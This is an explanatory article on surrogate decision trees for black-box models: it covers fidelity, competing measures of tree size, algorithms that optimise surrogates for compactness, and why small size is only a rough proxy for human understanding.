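# Tree size and explanation length as measures of interpretability, and what happens when they are optimised

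## What is a surrogate model, and how is its size measured?

A machine learning model is interpretable to the degree that a person can understand how it gets from an input to an output. Many models that lenders and hospitals rely on are barely interpretable. A neural network, or an ensemble of several hundred decision trees, combines so many numbers that nobody can trace an output by hand, and some vendors also keep the numbers secret. Researchers call such a model a black box.

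A surrogate is a second, much simpler model trained to imitate a black box, so that people can be shown the imitation instead. It is often a small decision tree or a short list of rules, and papers that propose one usually report its size as the number of leaves or rules. These counts measure compactness, and in practice they are also used to measure interpretability. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, call model simplicity a "widely used and practical proxy for transparency". A proxy is a quantity that people measure because the one they care about is expensive or hard to measure. Here they care about understanding, and counting leaves is much easier than running an experiment with readers.

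### Trees, rules and surrogates

A decision tree sorts inputs by a sequence of tests. Each internal node tests a feature of the input, such as whether an applicant's income exceeds some threshold. Each branch corresponds to an outcome of the test, and each leaf holds an output. The reader starts at the top node, the root, and follows the branches down to a leaf. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, note that every path from root to leaf amounts to an if-then rule whose conditions are the tests along the path, so a tree can be rewritten as a set of rules.

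A rule list is an ordered series of rules, such as "if A then refuse, else if B then approve, else refuse". The first rule whose conditions hold determines the output, and a default at the end applies to inputs that match no rule.

To build a surrogate for a bank's black-box lending model, an analyst runs past applications through the model, records its outputs, and trains a tree to predict them. Training the same algorithm on the actual repayment records instead yields a model that is small by design, which the bank could use to make its decisions. If it does, the path an application takes through that tree is the reason for the decision. A path through the surrogate is only a guess at how the black box decided, and may be wrong even if the two trees look alike.

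A global surrogate imitates the black box over all inputs, while a local surrogate imitates it only for inputs close to one case, such as one refused applicant. The analyst typically trains a local surrogate on synthetic variations of that case.

### Fidelity

The standard check on a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the black box. Write $b$ for the black box, $g$ for the surrogate and $P$ for the distribution that supplies the inputs. Then

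$$\mathrm{fidelity}(g,b;P)=\Pr_{x\sim P}\big[g(x)=b(x)\big]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[g(x_i)=b(x_i)\big],$$

where the sum runs over $n$ inputs drawn from $P$ and adds 1 for each agreement. Accuracy has the same form, with the true label $y_i$ in place of $b(x_i)$. A surrogate that copies the black box's mistakes along with everything else has high fidelity and mediocre accuracy, which is what one wants from an explanation.

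*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) gives some typical figures. Its black box was an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many small trees, and it predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A global surrogate tree with a maximum depth of 3 matched the black box's output on 92.1% of held-out records. The figure rose to 94.0% at depth 4 and 94.8% at depth 5. A tree of depth 5 can have 32 leaves, compared with 8 at depth 3, so the extra 2.7 points may require a much larger tree. But for about one record in thirteen, the smaller tree explains an output that the black box did not give.

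A fidelity score is hard to interpret without a baseline. On a credit data set where about 93% of the records share one label, State and colleagues' depth-3 surrogate reached 98.3%. If the black box gives that label about as often as it occurs in the data, a single-leaf tree that gives every record that label would already score around 93%. On a German credit data set, where the more common label covers 70% of the records, the surrogate reached only 76.7%.

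The choice of $P$ matters just as much, especially for local surrogates. On the same German data, local trees reached an average fidelity of 95.2%, and their rules were shorter, with an average of 2.03 conditions against 2.93. But the local fidelity was measured on synthetic applicants close to the case being explained, and for 35% of the cases the software could not find any nearby region with the opposite output. State and colleagues attribute such failures to neighbourhoods too narrow to cross the black box's decision boundary. If the black box outputs "refuse" everywhere in a neighbourhood, a tree with one leaf has perfect fidelity but does not show the applicant what would change the decision. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) therefore recommends that analysts report how they defined the neighbourhood and the fraction of test cases on which the local fit is acceptable.

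When the output is a number such as a probability, a surrogate has to be judged by how close its outputs are to the original model's, instead of how often they agree. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) measures this as the root-mean-square difference between the two models' outputs over 50,000 synthetic inputs within a set radius of the case being explained.

Some surrogates match the black box perfectly. Vidal and Ferry describe an algorithm that converts a random forest, an ensemble whose trees vote on the output, into the smallest single tree that gives the same output on every possible input. The single tree's fidelity is therefore 1 on any input distribution, but it computes the output without a vote. Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model computes its output, is a stricter requirement than fidelity, and comparing outputs cannot establish it.

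### Counting the size of a tree

Suppose an analyst fits the following surrogate to a bank's loan model. The tree is invented.

```
income > 40k?
├── yes: debt > 10k?
│        ├── yes: refuse
│        └── no:  approve
└── no:  employed > 5 years?
         ├── yes: income > 30k?
         │        ├── yes: approve
         │        └── no:  refuse
         └── no:  refuse
```

A colleague proposes a different tree, which agrees with the bank's model equally often. This tree is a chain: it refuses if debt exceeds 10k; otherwise it refuses if employment is 5 years or less; otherwise it approves if income exceeds 30k and refuses if it does not. The usual size measures give the following values.

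| Measure | Definition | Loan tree | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Tests on the longest path from root to leaf | 3 | 3 |
| Leaves | End points of the tree | 5 | 4 |
| Internal nodes | Tests in the whole tree | 4 | 3 |
| Mean path length (mean leaf depth) | Tests per path, averaged over the leaves | 2.4 | 2.25 |
| Number of rules | If-then rules, one for each leaf | 5 | 4 |
| Conditions per rule | Mean number of conditions, after dropping redundant ones | 2.2 | 2.25 |
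| Distinct features | Different features in the whole tree | 3 | 3 |
| Distinct features per path, maximum | Different features on the path that has most of them | 2 | 3 |
| Distinct features per path, mean | The same count, averaged over the leaves | 2 | 2.25 |

The chain has fewer leaves, internal nodes and rules than the loan tree, and a shorter mean path length. The two trees have the same depth. The loan tree is smaller when measured by distinct features per path, because its longest path tests income twice and so has three tests but only two features. An analyst could therefore choose either tree as the "more interpretable" one and cite a number to justify the choice.

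The comparison in the row for conditions per rule depends on whether redundant conditions are counted. One path of the loan tree requires income of at most 40k and, two steps later, income of at most 30k, which makes the first condition redundant. REASONX, State and colleagues' explanation tool, drops such conditions, which gives the loan tree an average of 2.2 conditions per rule. If they are counted, the average is 2.4, which is higher than the chain's.

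The average also depends on how the leaves are weighted. The figure of 2.4 counts all five leaves equally, though few applicants may reach some of them. If one applicant in ten reaches the second income test, the average applicant goes through only 2.1 tests.

A rule list can contain fewer conditions than the written-out paths of an equivalent tree, yet require more checks for a given case. The loan tree is exactly equivalent to this list: approve if income exceeds 40k and debt is at most 10k; else refuse if income exceeds 40k; else approve if income exceeds 30k and employment exceeds 5 years; else refuse. The list has three rules and a default, with five conditions in all, while the tree written out path by path has twelve. But for an applicant with an income of 35k and three years in the job, the tree reaches "refuse" after two tests, while a reader of the list has to check four conditions,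 two of them the same question about 40k. Guidotti and colleagues warn that readers cannot interpret a rule in an ordered list independently of the rules above it, and they suggest the average number of conditions a reader evaluates per case as a more accurate measure than the total. They also call the usual size counts a rough approximation of complexity.

How much can the choice of measure matter on real data? Souza, Cicalese and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules*, took up the count of distinct features per path, which they call explanation size. For a leaf $\ell$ it is the number of different features that the tests between the root and $\ell$ use. For a whole tree they take either the largest value over the leaves or the average

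$$\mathrm{expl}_{avg}(T)=\sum_{\ell} w(\ell)\,\mathrm{expl}(\ell),$$

where $w(\ell)$ is the total weight of the cases that end up in leaf $\ell$. With equal weights that add up to 1, this is the average over cases.

Their opening example uses Sensorless, a drive-diagnosis data set with numbered features. They built one tree with CART, the standard greedy algorithm, and another with their own algorithm, which favours features already on the path. The trees have the same size and similar accuracy. In each tree, one leaf covers about 11,500 training examples of the same class. The CART tree's rule for that leaf has a range for feature 11, a lower bound on feature 9 and an upper bound on feature 10. The other tree's rule has only a range for feature 11. Node count does not capture this difference, though most people would surely rather read the second rule.

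Over 20 data sets, the new algorithm reduced the average explanation size from 3.97 to 2.93, with an accuracy of 82.3% compared with CART's 82.2%. On a set of credit-card defaults, explanation size fell from 4.29 to 1.45 with no loss of accuracy, but on a letter-recognition set the shorter rules lowered accuracy by three points. The result shows that two measures of size can diverge with almost no loss of accuracy. Souza and colleagues scored the trees on data and did not test them on readers, so the result does not show which measure a reader would notice.

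They also proved that the conflict extends beyond these data sets. Among trees that classify every training case correctly, there is always one with the smallest possible worst-case explanation size and a depth of at most twice the minimum plus $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of cases. The extra depth is sometimes unavoidable. For a fixed number of classes, there are problems on which every tree with depth within a constant factor of the minimum has a worst-case explanation size larger than the minimum by a factor that grows with $\log n$.

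### What the counts stand in for

Most of these measures reflect a property that Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton points out that for trees this can refer to the size of the whole tree or to the length of a single path through it, and that the whole tree can grow much faster. A balanced tree of depth 10 contains 1,023 tests, but each decision uses only ten of them. Such a tree may be manageable for a customer who wants to check her own refusal, but it will not be for an auditor who has to vouch for all of it.

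A model's type does not guarantee that it is interpretable. Lipton argues that a deep enough tree or an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network, and *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a very large number of simple rules would stop a person from working out the decision in their head.

Simulatability depends on people as well as models, so the direct way to measure it is to test people. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and took the rate of correct answers as the score, while noting that no standard protocol exists. Many researchers skip this step. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, treats a cap on the depth of its decision trees as enough to ensure simulatability.

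*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation. Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on a real task. For example, loan officers use the surrogate on actual files, and the experimenter records whether they catch more wrong refusals. Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people but simplifies the task. In forward simulation, for instance, participants see the loan tree and an invented applicant and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Functionally-grounded evaluation has no participants, so the experimenter just counts the loan tree's five leaves and reports the number.

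Doshi-Velez and Kim accept the leaf count, which is easy to compute, for immature methods or where an experiment on people would be unethical. But they consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or the measure. Anyone who claims success because their trees are sparser than a rival's is assuming that somebody has run those experiments. This assumption matters even more when an algorithm minimises the count instead of just reporting it, because a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people make it a target (Goodhart's law).

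## How is a surrogate optimised for compactness?

A larger tree can usually imitate a black box more closely, so an algorithm that builds surrogates needs a rule for when to stop adding leaves. A common rule subtracts a charge for size from fidelity. If $|g|$ is the number of leaves of the surrogate $g$, the algorithm looks for

$$\max_{g}\;\mathrm{fidelity}(g,b;P)-\lambda\,|g|,$$

where the penalty $\lambda$ is the amount of fidelity an extra leaf has to add to be worth including. The constrained form of the problem sets a limit $k$ instead, and asks for the highest fidelity among trees with $|g|\le k$.

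Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the best trees with 4, 8, 16 and 32 leaves have fidelities of 0.84, 0.90, 0.93 and 0.94. The table gives their scores under three penalties, with the highest score in each column in bold.

| Leaves | Fidelity | Score, penalty 0.02 | Score, penalty 0.01 | Score, penalty 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.84 | **0.76** | 0.80 | 0.832 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.74 | **0.82** | 0.884 |
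| 16 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.77 | **0.898** |
| 32 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.876 |

Going from 4 leaves to 8 raises fidelity by 0.06, or 0.015 per added leaf, so the 8-leaf tree scores better than the 4-leaf tree whenever the penalty per leaf is below 0.015. The 16-leaf tree scores best once the penalty falls below 0.00375, and the 32-leaf tree only once it falls below 0.000625.

Limiting the number of leaves and penalising leaves mostly lead to the same trees, but not always. If the candidates also included a tree with 12 leaves and a fidelity of 0.91, a limit of 12 leaves would select it, but no penalty would. On a plot of fidelity against number of leaves, this tree lies below the straight line between the 8-leaf and 16-leaf trees, so one of those two always has a higher penalised score.

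Setting the penalty to 0.01 per leaf amounts to a claim that removing one leaf is worth losing one percentage point of fidelity, and that the fifth leaf burdens the reader as much as the thirty-second. An experiment could test that claim by measuring how many more mistakes readers make as trees grow, but in practice the trade-off tends to be set by things other than human understanding. For example, LIME is a popular tool that explains single outputs with a local linear surrogate. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, write LIME's objective as the sum of a complexity term, which counts the non-zero coefficients, and a loss, which adds up weighted squared differences from the black box over a set of synthetic inputs. If one takes the formula literally, doubling the number of synthetic inputs roughly doubles the loss but leaves the count unchanged, which justifies longer explanations for a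 reason unrelated to the reader.

Something similar happens in Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, a comparison of 12 ways to approximate a forest. For models that output a number, one of their scores is an adapted Akaike information criterion,

$$n_{\text{test}}\log(\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{test}})+2D,$$

where $D$ is the number of decisions in the model and $\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{test}}$ is its mean squared error against the true outcomes. Lower is better, so an extra decision pays for itself if it multiplies the error by less than $e^{-2/n_{\text{test}}}$. With 200 test cases, that requires a reduction of about 1%. With 50,000, a reduction of 0.004% is enough. Their simulations include test sets of both sizes, so the price of a decision differs by a factor of 250 between them.

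### Querying the black box

Even after the analyst has picked a penalty or a limit, the search is difficult. Finding the optimal tree is NP-complete (Upadhya and Cohen, 2026, *Literati*), so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Most methods therefore grow the tree greedily, adding whichever split looks best at each step. Greedy growth soon runs short of data. If 400 records spread evenly over a tree of depth 5, each leaf gets about a dozen. Unlike an ordinary tree, a surrogate can get around this shortage, because the black box will label any input the analyst makes up.

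Craven and Shavlik (1995) exploited this early on, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their algorithm, TREPAN, starts with a single leaf and repeatedly splits the leaf $\ell$ with the largest value of

$$\mathrm{reach}(\ell)\times\big(1-\mathrm{fidelity}(\ell)\big),$$

which is the estimated share of inputs that end up in the leaf multiplied by the share of those on which the leaf disagrees with the network. A leaf that 30% of loan applicants reach, with 80% agreement, scores 0.06. It goes ahead of a leaf that 5% of applicants reach with 50% agreement, which scores 0.025.

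Before it splits a leaf, TREPAN checks how many training records reach it. If there are too few, it generates synthetic inputs that satisfy every test on the path from the root and queries the network for their labels. It then looks for the test that best separates the network's outputs. This can be an m-of-n test, which is true if at least $m$ of $n$ listed conditions hold, such as "at least two of: income over 40k, debt of at most 10k, more than 5 years employed". TREPAN starts from the best single condition and tries adding others. An ordinary tree needs five internal nodes to express that two-of-three test, so m-of-n tests can cut the node count sharply, although the reader still has to check the conditions. TREPAN stops growing the tree when the remaining leaves are almost pure or the tree reaches the analyst's cap on internal nodes, so it uses the constrained form of the objective.

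Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, follow the same plan with a more explicit model of the inputs. They first fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the training data, and this mixture serves as $P$. For a leaf whose path imposes the conditions $C$, they then compute the impurity

$$H(C)=\Big(1-\sum_{y}\Pr\nolimits_{x\sim P}[b(x)=y\mid C]^2\Big)\Pr\nolimits_{x\sim P}[C],$$

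and they choose the feature and threshold that most reduce it, with the impurities of the two new leaves added together. Suppose that 20% of inputs reach a leaf and the black box refuses half of them. The impurity is $0.5\times0.2=0.10$. A split into two equal parts, with 90% of the inputs in each part sharing an output, leaves an impurity of 0.018 on each side, a gain of 0.064. At a leaf that only 2% of inputs reach, even a perfect split gains at most 0.01. Under a tight size limit the splits therefore go to common cases, and an unusual applicant is more likely to end up in a leaf that describes the black box badly.

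The method differs from its predecessors in its sampling step. The tests on the path to a leaf confine each feature to an interval, so together they describe a box. Because the Gaussians in the mixture are aligned with the feature axes, the probability that each one assigns to the box is a product of one-dimensional probabilities. The algorithm picks a Gaussian with probability proportional to its weight inside the box, then draws each feature from that Gaussian, truncated to the feature's interval, so every draw lands in the leaf. An older method, born-again trees, draws from the whole distribution and discards the samples that miss the leaf, so it would need about a million draws to collect a thousand samples for a leaf that one input in a thousand reaches.

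Bastani and colleagues proved that, as the number of samples grows, their tree approaches the one the greedy procedure would build with unlimited data. That tree is not necessarily the best of its size, and the analyst still has to choose the size. The extracted trees imitated the original model more closely than CART trees did in all 12 combinations of data set and model tested. For a forest trained on prostate cancer data, for instance, the extracted tree had a fidelity of 0.900 and the CART tree 0.818, measured as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

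The trees were not very stable. Repeated extractions from a model of diabetes risk produced pairs of trees that had the same test at 52% of corresponding nodes with 2,000 samples per split, and at 67% with 20,000. Even with the larger sample, about a third of the tests a reader sees could have been different in another run. The figures for the born-again method were 22% and 25%.

Bastani and colleagues also tested readers, which is unusual in this literature. They recruited 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning and asked them about two surrogates for the diabetes forest, a tree with 31 nodes and a much shorter rule list. The questions included how the surrogate would classify a given patient and which group of patients a programme to stop smoking should target. The students answered significantly more accurately with the tree (p = 0.02). They had particular trouble with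 the list's else-if structure. Only 65% worked out that just its first three lines matter for patients on arthritis medication, while 91% answered the corresponding question about the tree correctly. In a second comparison, on a controller that balances a pole on a cart, a 15-node tree did no worse than a smaller set of rules, but the difference was not significant.

A size count would have ranked the two diabetes surrogates in the wrong order for the students. This doesn't show that adding nodes helps, because the surrogates differed in form as well as size. The tree appeared as a diagram and the list as program text, and the experimenters had to adapt the questions to each. The experiment also didn't include larger or smaller versions of the same tree, which one would need to set $\lambda$.

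The same study gives a good reason to want a readable tree. In the branch for patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree assigned a low risk of diabetes to anyone with one of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had seen a doctor in the past year and had probably received advice on lowering their risk. The data fitted this explanation, since patients in the group with no earlier visits had a higher risk than patients with one. Anyone using the forest to allocate preventive care might therefore have withdrawn it from people who needed it. None of the features in that branch was among the forest's top 40 by a standard importance score, so a ranked list of features would have hidden the problem.

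### Training the black box to suit the tree

TREPAN and model extraction take the black box as given. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Sparsity*, change the black box instead, so that a small tree can imitate it. Their method, tree regularisation, trains a neural network with weights $W$ by minimising

$$\sum_{n}\mathrm{loss}\big(y_n,b_W(x_n)\big)+\lambda\,\Omega(W).$$

To compute $\Omega(W)$, one runs the training inputs through the network, fits a decision tree to the outputs, and averages the tree's path length over those inputs. Wu and colleagues chose this measure because it reflects how much work it takes to simulate the model on a typical input.

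Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights according to how small changes in them affect the objective. A small change usually leaves the fitted tree exactly as it was and occasionally changes its shape abruptly, so $\Omega$ has no useful gradient. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, small network to estimate the path length from the weights $W$. To collect its training examples, they save the main network's weights at various points during training, fit a tree each time and record the true path length. The estimate is differentiable, so the main network can be trained using its gradient. As the weights move away from those in the examples, the estimate becomes less accurate, so they retrain the second network on fresh examples.

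Tree regularisation was tested on synthetic data and on real tasks, including predicting outcomes for intensive-care patients with sepsis and for patients on HIV therapy. When the trees had to be small, the tree-regularised networks predicted better than networks trained with the usual penalties on the size of the weights. This is an advantage over fitting a surrogate afterwards, since a network trained to have a simpler decision rule can be described by a smaller tree. But the tree still only approximates the network, so its fidelity has to be checked. Training also penalises only an estimate of path length, which is itself a proxy for how easily a person can simulate the model.

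### When does a small tree exist?

All of these methods assume that a small tree with high fidelity exists. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) worked out when this is true in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*. They take a black box $c$ with yes/no outputs and a family $\mathcal H$ of tests the tree may use, and define a tree's error as one minus its fidelity. They call $c$ approximable if, for every distribution $P$ and every $\varepsilon>0$, some finite tree has error at most $\varepsilon$. They call it interpretable if, in addition, a single function of $\varepsilon$ bounds the required tree depth for every distribution, at least once $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

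Bressan and colleagues proved that there are only three cases, provided that $\mathcal H$ is not too rich (it must have a finite VC dimension, as threshold tests on a fixed number of features do). Either $c$ is not approximable, or it is approximable but no function of the error limits the depth, or some constant depth is enough for every distribution and every level of error. No black box falls between the last two cases, with a limit on depth that must grow as the error shrinks.

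Their example is a disk in the plane, where the black box outputs "yes" inside the disk and "no" outside.

- If the tree may test only the horizontal coordinate, it cannot tell a point in the disk from a point directly above it, and no amount of depth helps.
- If it may test which side of any straight line a point lies on, it can approximate the disk as closely as one likes. But if the inputs crowd around the edge of the disk, the tree needs more and more lines to follow the curve, and there is no limit on how many.
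- If no inputs fall in a thin ring just outside the disk, a polygon fits inside the ring, and a tree that checks the sides of the polygon makes no errors under any distribution that respects the gap.

Whether inputs can come arbitrarily close to the boundary determines which of the last two cases applies. In the second case, a small surrogate may be accurate on last year's applicants, but there may be no small surrogate that is accurate on next year's if more of them fall close to the line between approval and refusal.

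The proof uses boosting, which combines weak predictors into a strong one. Suppose that trees of some depth $d$ can always do slightly better than a coin flip, with an error of at most $\tfrac12-\gamma$ under every distribution. Then a fixed number $r$ of such trees can vote, and their vote can be written as a single tree of depth at most $rd$ by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, and so on. If no depth $d$ achieves this, the proof constructs a distribution under which any proposed depth limit fails.

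A constant depth need not be a small one, however. A related bound in the paper, which holds for any family of tests, gives a depth of at most

$$\frac{d}{2\gamma^2}\log\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}.$$

With $d=3$, $\gamma=0.1$ and a target fidelity of 95%, the bound comes to several hundred. The shallowest adequate tree may be far smaller, but the theorem alone does not guarantee a readable one. It also does not help to find the tree, because Bressan and colleagues explicitly set aside the computation and data needed to do so.

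They also extend the result from depth to a broad class of size measures. A measure qualifies if it gives zero to a single test and if combining or negating expressions increases it by a limited amount. They note that a measure giving zero to everything also qualifies, though it would be of no interest. The theory concerns whether small approximations exist and assumes that the chosen measure of size is the one that matters to a reader.

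### How recent papers choose a size

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 give examples, not a survey, of how researchers make this choice. Only Mairhöfer and colleagues' comparison is about imitating a black box. In the others, researchers train small trees for direct use, where fidelity is not an issue but the case for small size is the same.

In *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, Upadhya and Cohen (2025) let each node apply a curve to a feature instead of a single threshold, so one node can send both low and high incomes left and middle incomes right. *DT-PBO* (2025) builds a tree from a person's choices between pairs of options and uses it to decide which pair to show next. This tree is also called a surrogate, but it stands in for the person's unknown preferences rather than for another model.

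| Paper | Measure of size | Limit | Reason for the limit | What the main results measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upadhya and Cohen (2025) | Depth, nodes | Depth 2 to 6 | Earlier paper used this range | Accuracy |
| Upadhya and Cohen (2026) | Internal nodes, jumps in the curves, depth | Set by the analyst | Interpretability, less overfitting | Accuracy |
| Mairhöfer and colleagues | Splits, rule conditions or coefficients | At least 10% of training records per leaf, for most trees | Comparability between methods | Similarity to the forest, size, accuracy, run time |
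| *DT-PBO* | Depth | None in advance; 4 to 6 usually enough | Quality of the option found | Quality of the option found, accuracy, run time |

The depth range of 2 to 6, which Upadhya and Cohen call reasonable, comes from Souza and colleagues, who evaluated their trees on data but did not test them with readers. Upadhya and Cohen also cite evidence about people, *What Makes Classification Trees Comprehensible?* (2016), for the claim that comprehension depends heavily on depth and the number of leaves. That evidence supports preferring smaller trees, but not a maximum depth of 6 in particular. The main selling point of Upadhya and Cohen's own trees, which use curves over pairs of features, is that on two data sets they did about as well at depth 2 as rival trees did at depth 6. Whether this helps a reader depends on how hard the curves are to read. Upadhya and Cohen concede that a curve can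 be harder to read than a threshold, and they leave experiments with people to future work.

*Literati* partly fixes this by penalising the curves too. Its objective adds up the number of training errors, a penalty $\lambda$ for each internal node and a further penalty $\alpha$ for each jump in a node's curve, under a limit on depth. An ordinary threshold has one jump, so it has to remove more than $\lambda+\alpha$ training errors to be worth adding. Upadhya and Cohen say that limiting depth improves interpretability, that the limits also reduce overfitting, and that analysts can tune them. Avoiding overfitting is a good reason to keep a tree small, but an analyst who tunes the limits for accuracy on held-out data will get the tree that predicts best, which may be larger or smaller than the one a reader would want.

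Mairhöfer and colleagues are more careful and call size "one surrogate for interpretability". To compare the methods fairly, they require each leaf to hold at least 10% of the records, which allows at most about ten leaves. The comparison is still not quite fair, because they count splits for some trees and rule conditions for others. The loan tree has four splits but twelve conditions when written out path by path, so its size could triple depending on which algorithm produced it. Their results also show that a compact model can be less faithful to the forest. The method that consistently gave the smallest models builds one artificial tree to represent the forest. In the simulations with numerical outcomes, its outputs were among the furthest from the forest's.

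*DT-PBO* uses trees of depth 4 to 6 because its algorithm needs that depth to find a person's preferred option, and it addresses readability later. In one case study, which ranks patient messages by urgency, the main text shows a tree pruned for readability and an appendix shows the full tree. A clinician who studied only the pruned tree would see a simplification of the model that ranks the messages.

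## Why is small taken to mean understandable?

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (Islam, Eberle and colleagues, 2021), a survey of explanation methods, describes interpretability measures that need no participants as relying on "known truths", such as that a shallower tree is more explainable. There are good arguments for this belief, but not all of them concern how well readers understand a tree.

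### Large trees and limited memory

The simplest argument is that a very large tree is too much for a person to take in. A binary tree with about 5,000 nodes has roughly 2,500 tests and as many leaves. An auditor who spends ten seconds on each leaf needs about seven hours to read it once, and she clearly will not remember how it all fits together. If a tree with 8 leaves has the same fidelity, she should obviously get that one.

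Even if nobody can understand a tree with 5,000 nodes, it doesn't follow that a tree with 8 leaves is easier to understand than one with 14. Understanding might fall a little with every leaf, or stay level up to fifty leaves and then drop sharply. It might even rise at first, because the smallest trees leave out things the reader needs to know. Extreme comparisons can also favour a supposed black box. *Introduction to Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016) points out that a very simple support vector machine may be more interpretable than a very complex decision tree, but that doesn't make support vector machines generally easier to read.

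A more specific argument comes from psychology. In a 1956 paper, George Miller estimated that short-term memory holds about seven items, and Islam and colleagues report that people can readily interpret models that use no more than seven pieces of information. A reader who has to keep a whole rule in mind while checking a case will probably make more mistakes with twelve conditions than with four. This supports keeping rules short, and so using measures like conditions per rule, more than it supports limiting the number of leaves.

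However, Miller's limit applies to what a reader has to remember, and she normally has the tree in front of her. She can follow it one test at a time and forget each test once she has passed it. In a balanced tree with 8 leaves she goes through three tests, and in one with 14 leaves at most four. Reciting the tree from memory is a different task, for which 8 leaves would be close to the limit and 14 well beyond it.

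Miller also noted that people can group several items into one, which he called a chunk. A loan officer may think of a steady job, a sufficient income and no missed payments as a single idea, a reliable borrower, while a student sees three conditions. Researchers call such a group a cognitive chunk, and the number of chunks in a rule depends on the reader. Islam and colleagues accept that the limit of seven varies between tasks and people, and that an expert may take in far more detail.

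Jacob Feldman's experiments on concept learning, published in 2000, also support the argument. People learned categories from examples, and they found a category harder to learn the longer its shortest logical description was. "Red and square" takes two conditions to write down, while "red or square but not both" takes four. But Feldman's participants had to discover the rule, while the reader of a surrogate gets it in writing. His measure also depends only on the shortest equivalent description, not on the form a reader sees. The loan tree and its equivalent rule list therefore have the same complexity by this measure, even though they have different numbers of conditions. Feldman's result is a reason to expect that people will find a simple decision rule easier to grasp, but it doesn't help an analyst decide how to write that rule down.

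### Occam's razor is about prediction

Occam's razor, as machine learning researchers use it, is the principle that one should choose the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the data equally well. The usual mathematical argument for it rests on counting. Suppose an analyst fixes a set $H$ of candidate models in advance and then checks them on $n$ random examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate $h$ satisfies

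$$\mathrm{error}(h)\le\mathrm{error}_{\text{train}}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

There are about two million descriptions of at most 20 bits. With 1,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is 9.4 percentage points for these descriptions and 27 points for descriptions of up to 200 bits. Because there are few short descriptions, one that fits the data well is less likely to do so by luck. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, a 2026 paper on decision-making, quotes Sterkenburg's recent defence of Occam's razor from statistical learning theory. Sterkenburg stresses that his argument does not assume that the true hypothesis is simple.

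Nothing in this formula measures whether a reader can understand the tree. The guarantee depends on the number of candidates, so it would be the same for any two million trees picked in advance, even if each had 5,000 nodes. The argument is also weaker for surrogates than for ordinary models, because the black box can label extra examples. With a million examples, the last term falls to 0.8 percentage points for descriptions of up to 200 bits, which leaves little overfitting for a small tree to prevent.

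The minimum description length principle turns Occam's razor into an objective. It selects the model that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the model and to describe the data given the model. If it takes ten bits to identify one misclassified applicant among 1,000, a leaf that takes 25 bits to describe is worth adding if it corrects at least three errors. But a short description can be hard to use. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, borrow an example from the cartoonist Randall Munroe, in which a driver has to take every left turn that doesn't lead onto a prime-numbered highway or a street named after a president. This may be the shortest description of the route, but most drivers would prefer a longer list of street names.

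The razor is controversial even as a claim about prediction. Webb (1996), in *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, tested the relevant version, that classifiers with less surface complexity will more often than not predict better. He made finished decision trees more complex without changing their performance on the training data, and their accuracy on unseen cases went up for a range of real-world tasks. This is compatible with the formula above, which limits how badly a model can do but doesn't imply that the larger of two models will do worse.

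According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, Pedro Domingos's 1999 critical review also rejects the claim that the simpler of two models with equal training error will generalise better. Domingos still considers Occam's razor relevant to machine learning, but as a preference for more comprehensible models. That preference does not establish that a tree with fewer leaves is more comprehensible, so it cannot justify counting leaves.

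### Size is cheap to measure

The practical argument for measuring size is harder to answer. An algorithm can count leaves millions of times during a search, everyone who counts them gets the same number, and nobody has to recruit participants. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, collect further arguments for automated measures. Critics of studies with human participants say the results are rarely replicable or even comparable, and that the online platforms used for recruitment often pay badly. Some also argue that participants favour simple explanations that match their expectations over explanations that describe the model more accurately.

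The last point supports some automated measures, such as tests of whether an explanation matches the model's behaviour, but not counting leaves, which favours simple explanations by design. Counting is also less objective than it looks, because the ranking of the loan tree and the chain depends on what one counts.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) offer one of the more careful defences of easily computed measures in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each situation, such as which engine a simulated lunar lander should fire. They trained about 40,000 simple policies to imitate expert neural networks on control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games. These policies included decision trees, linear formulas, small neural networks and oblique trees, whose tests use weighted sums of features.

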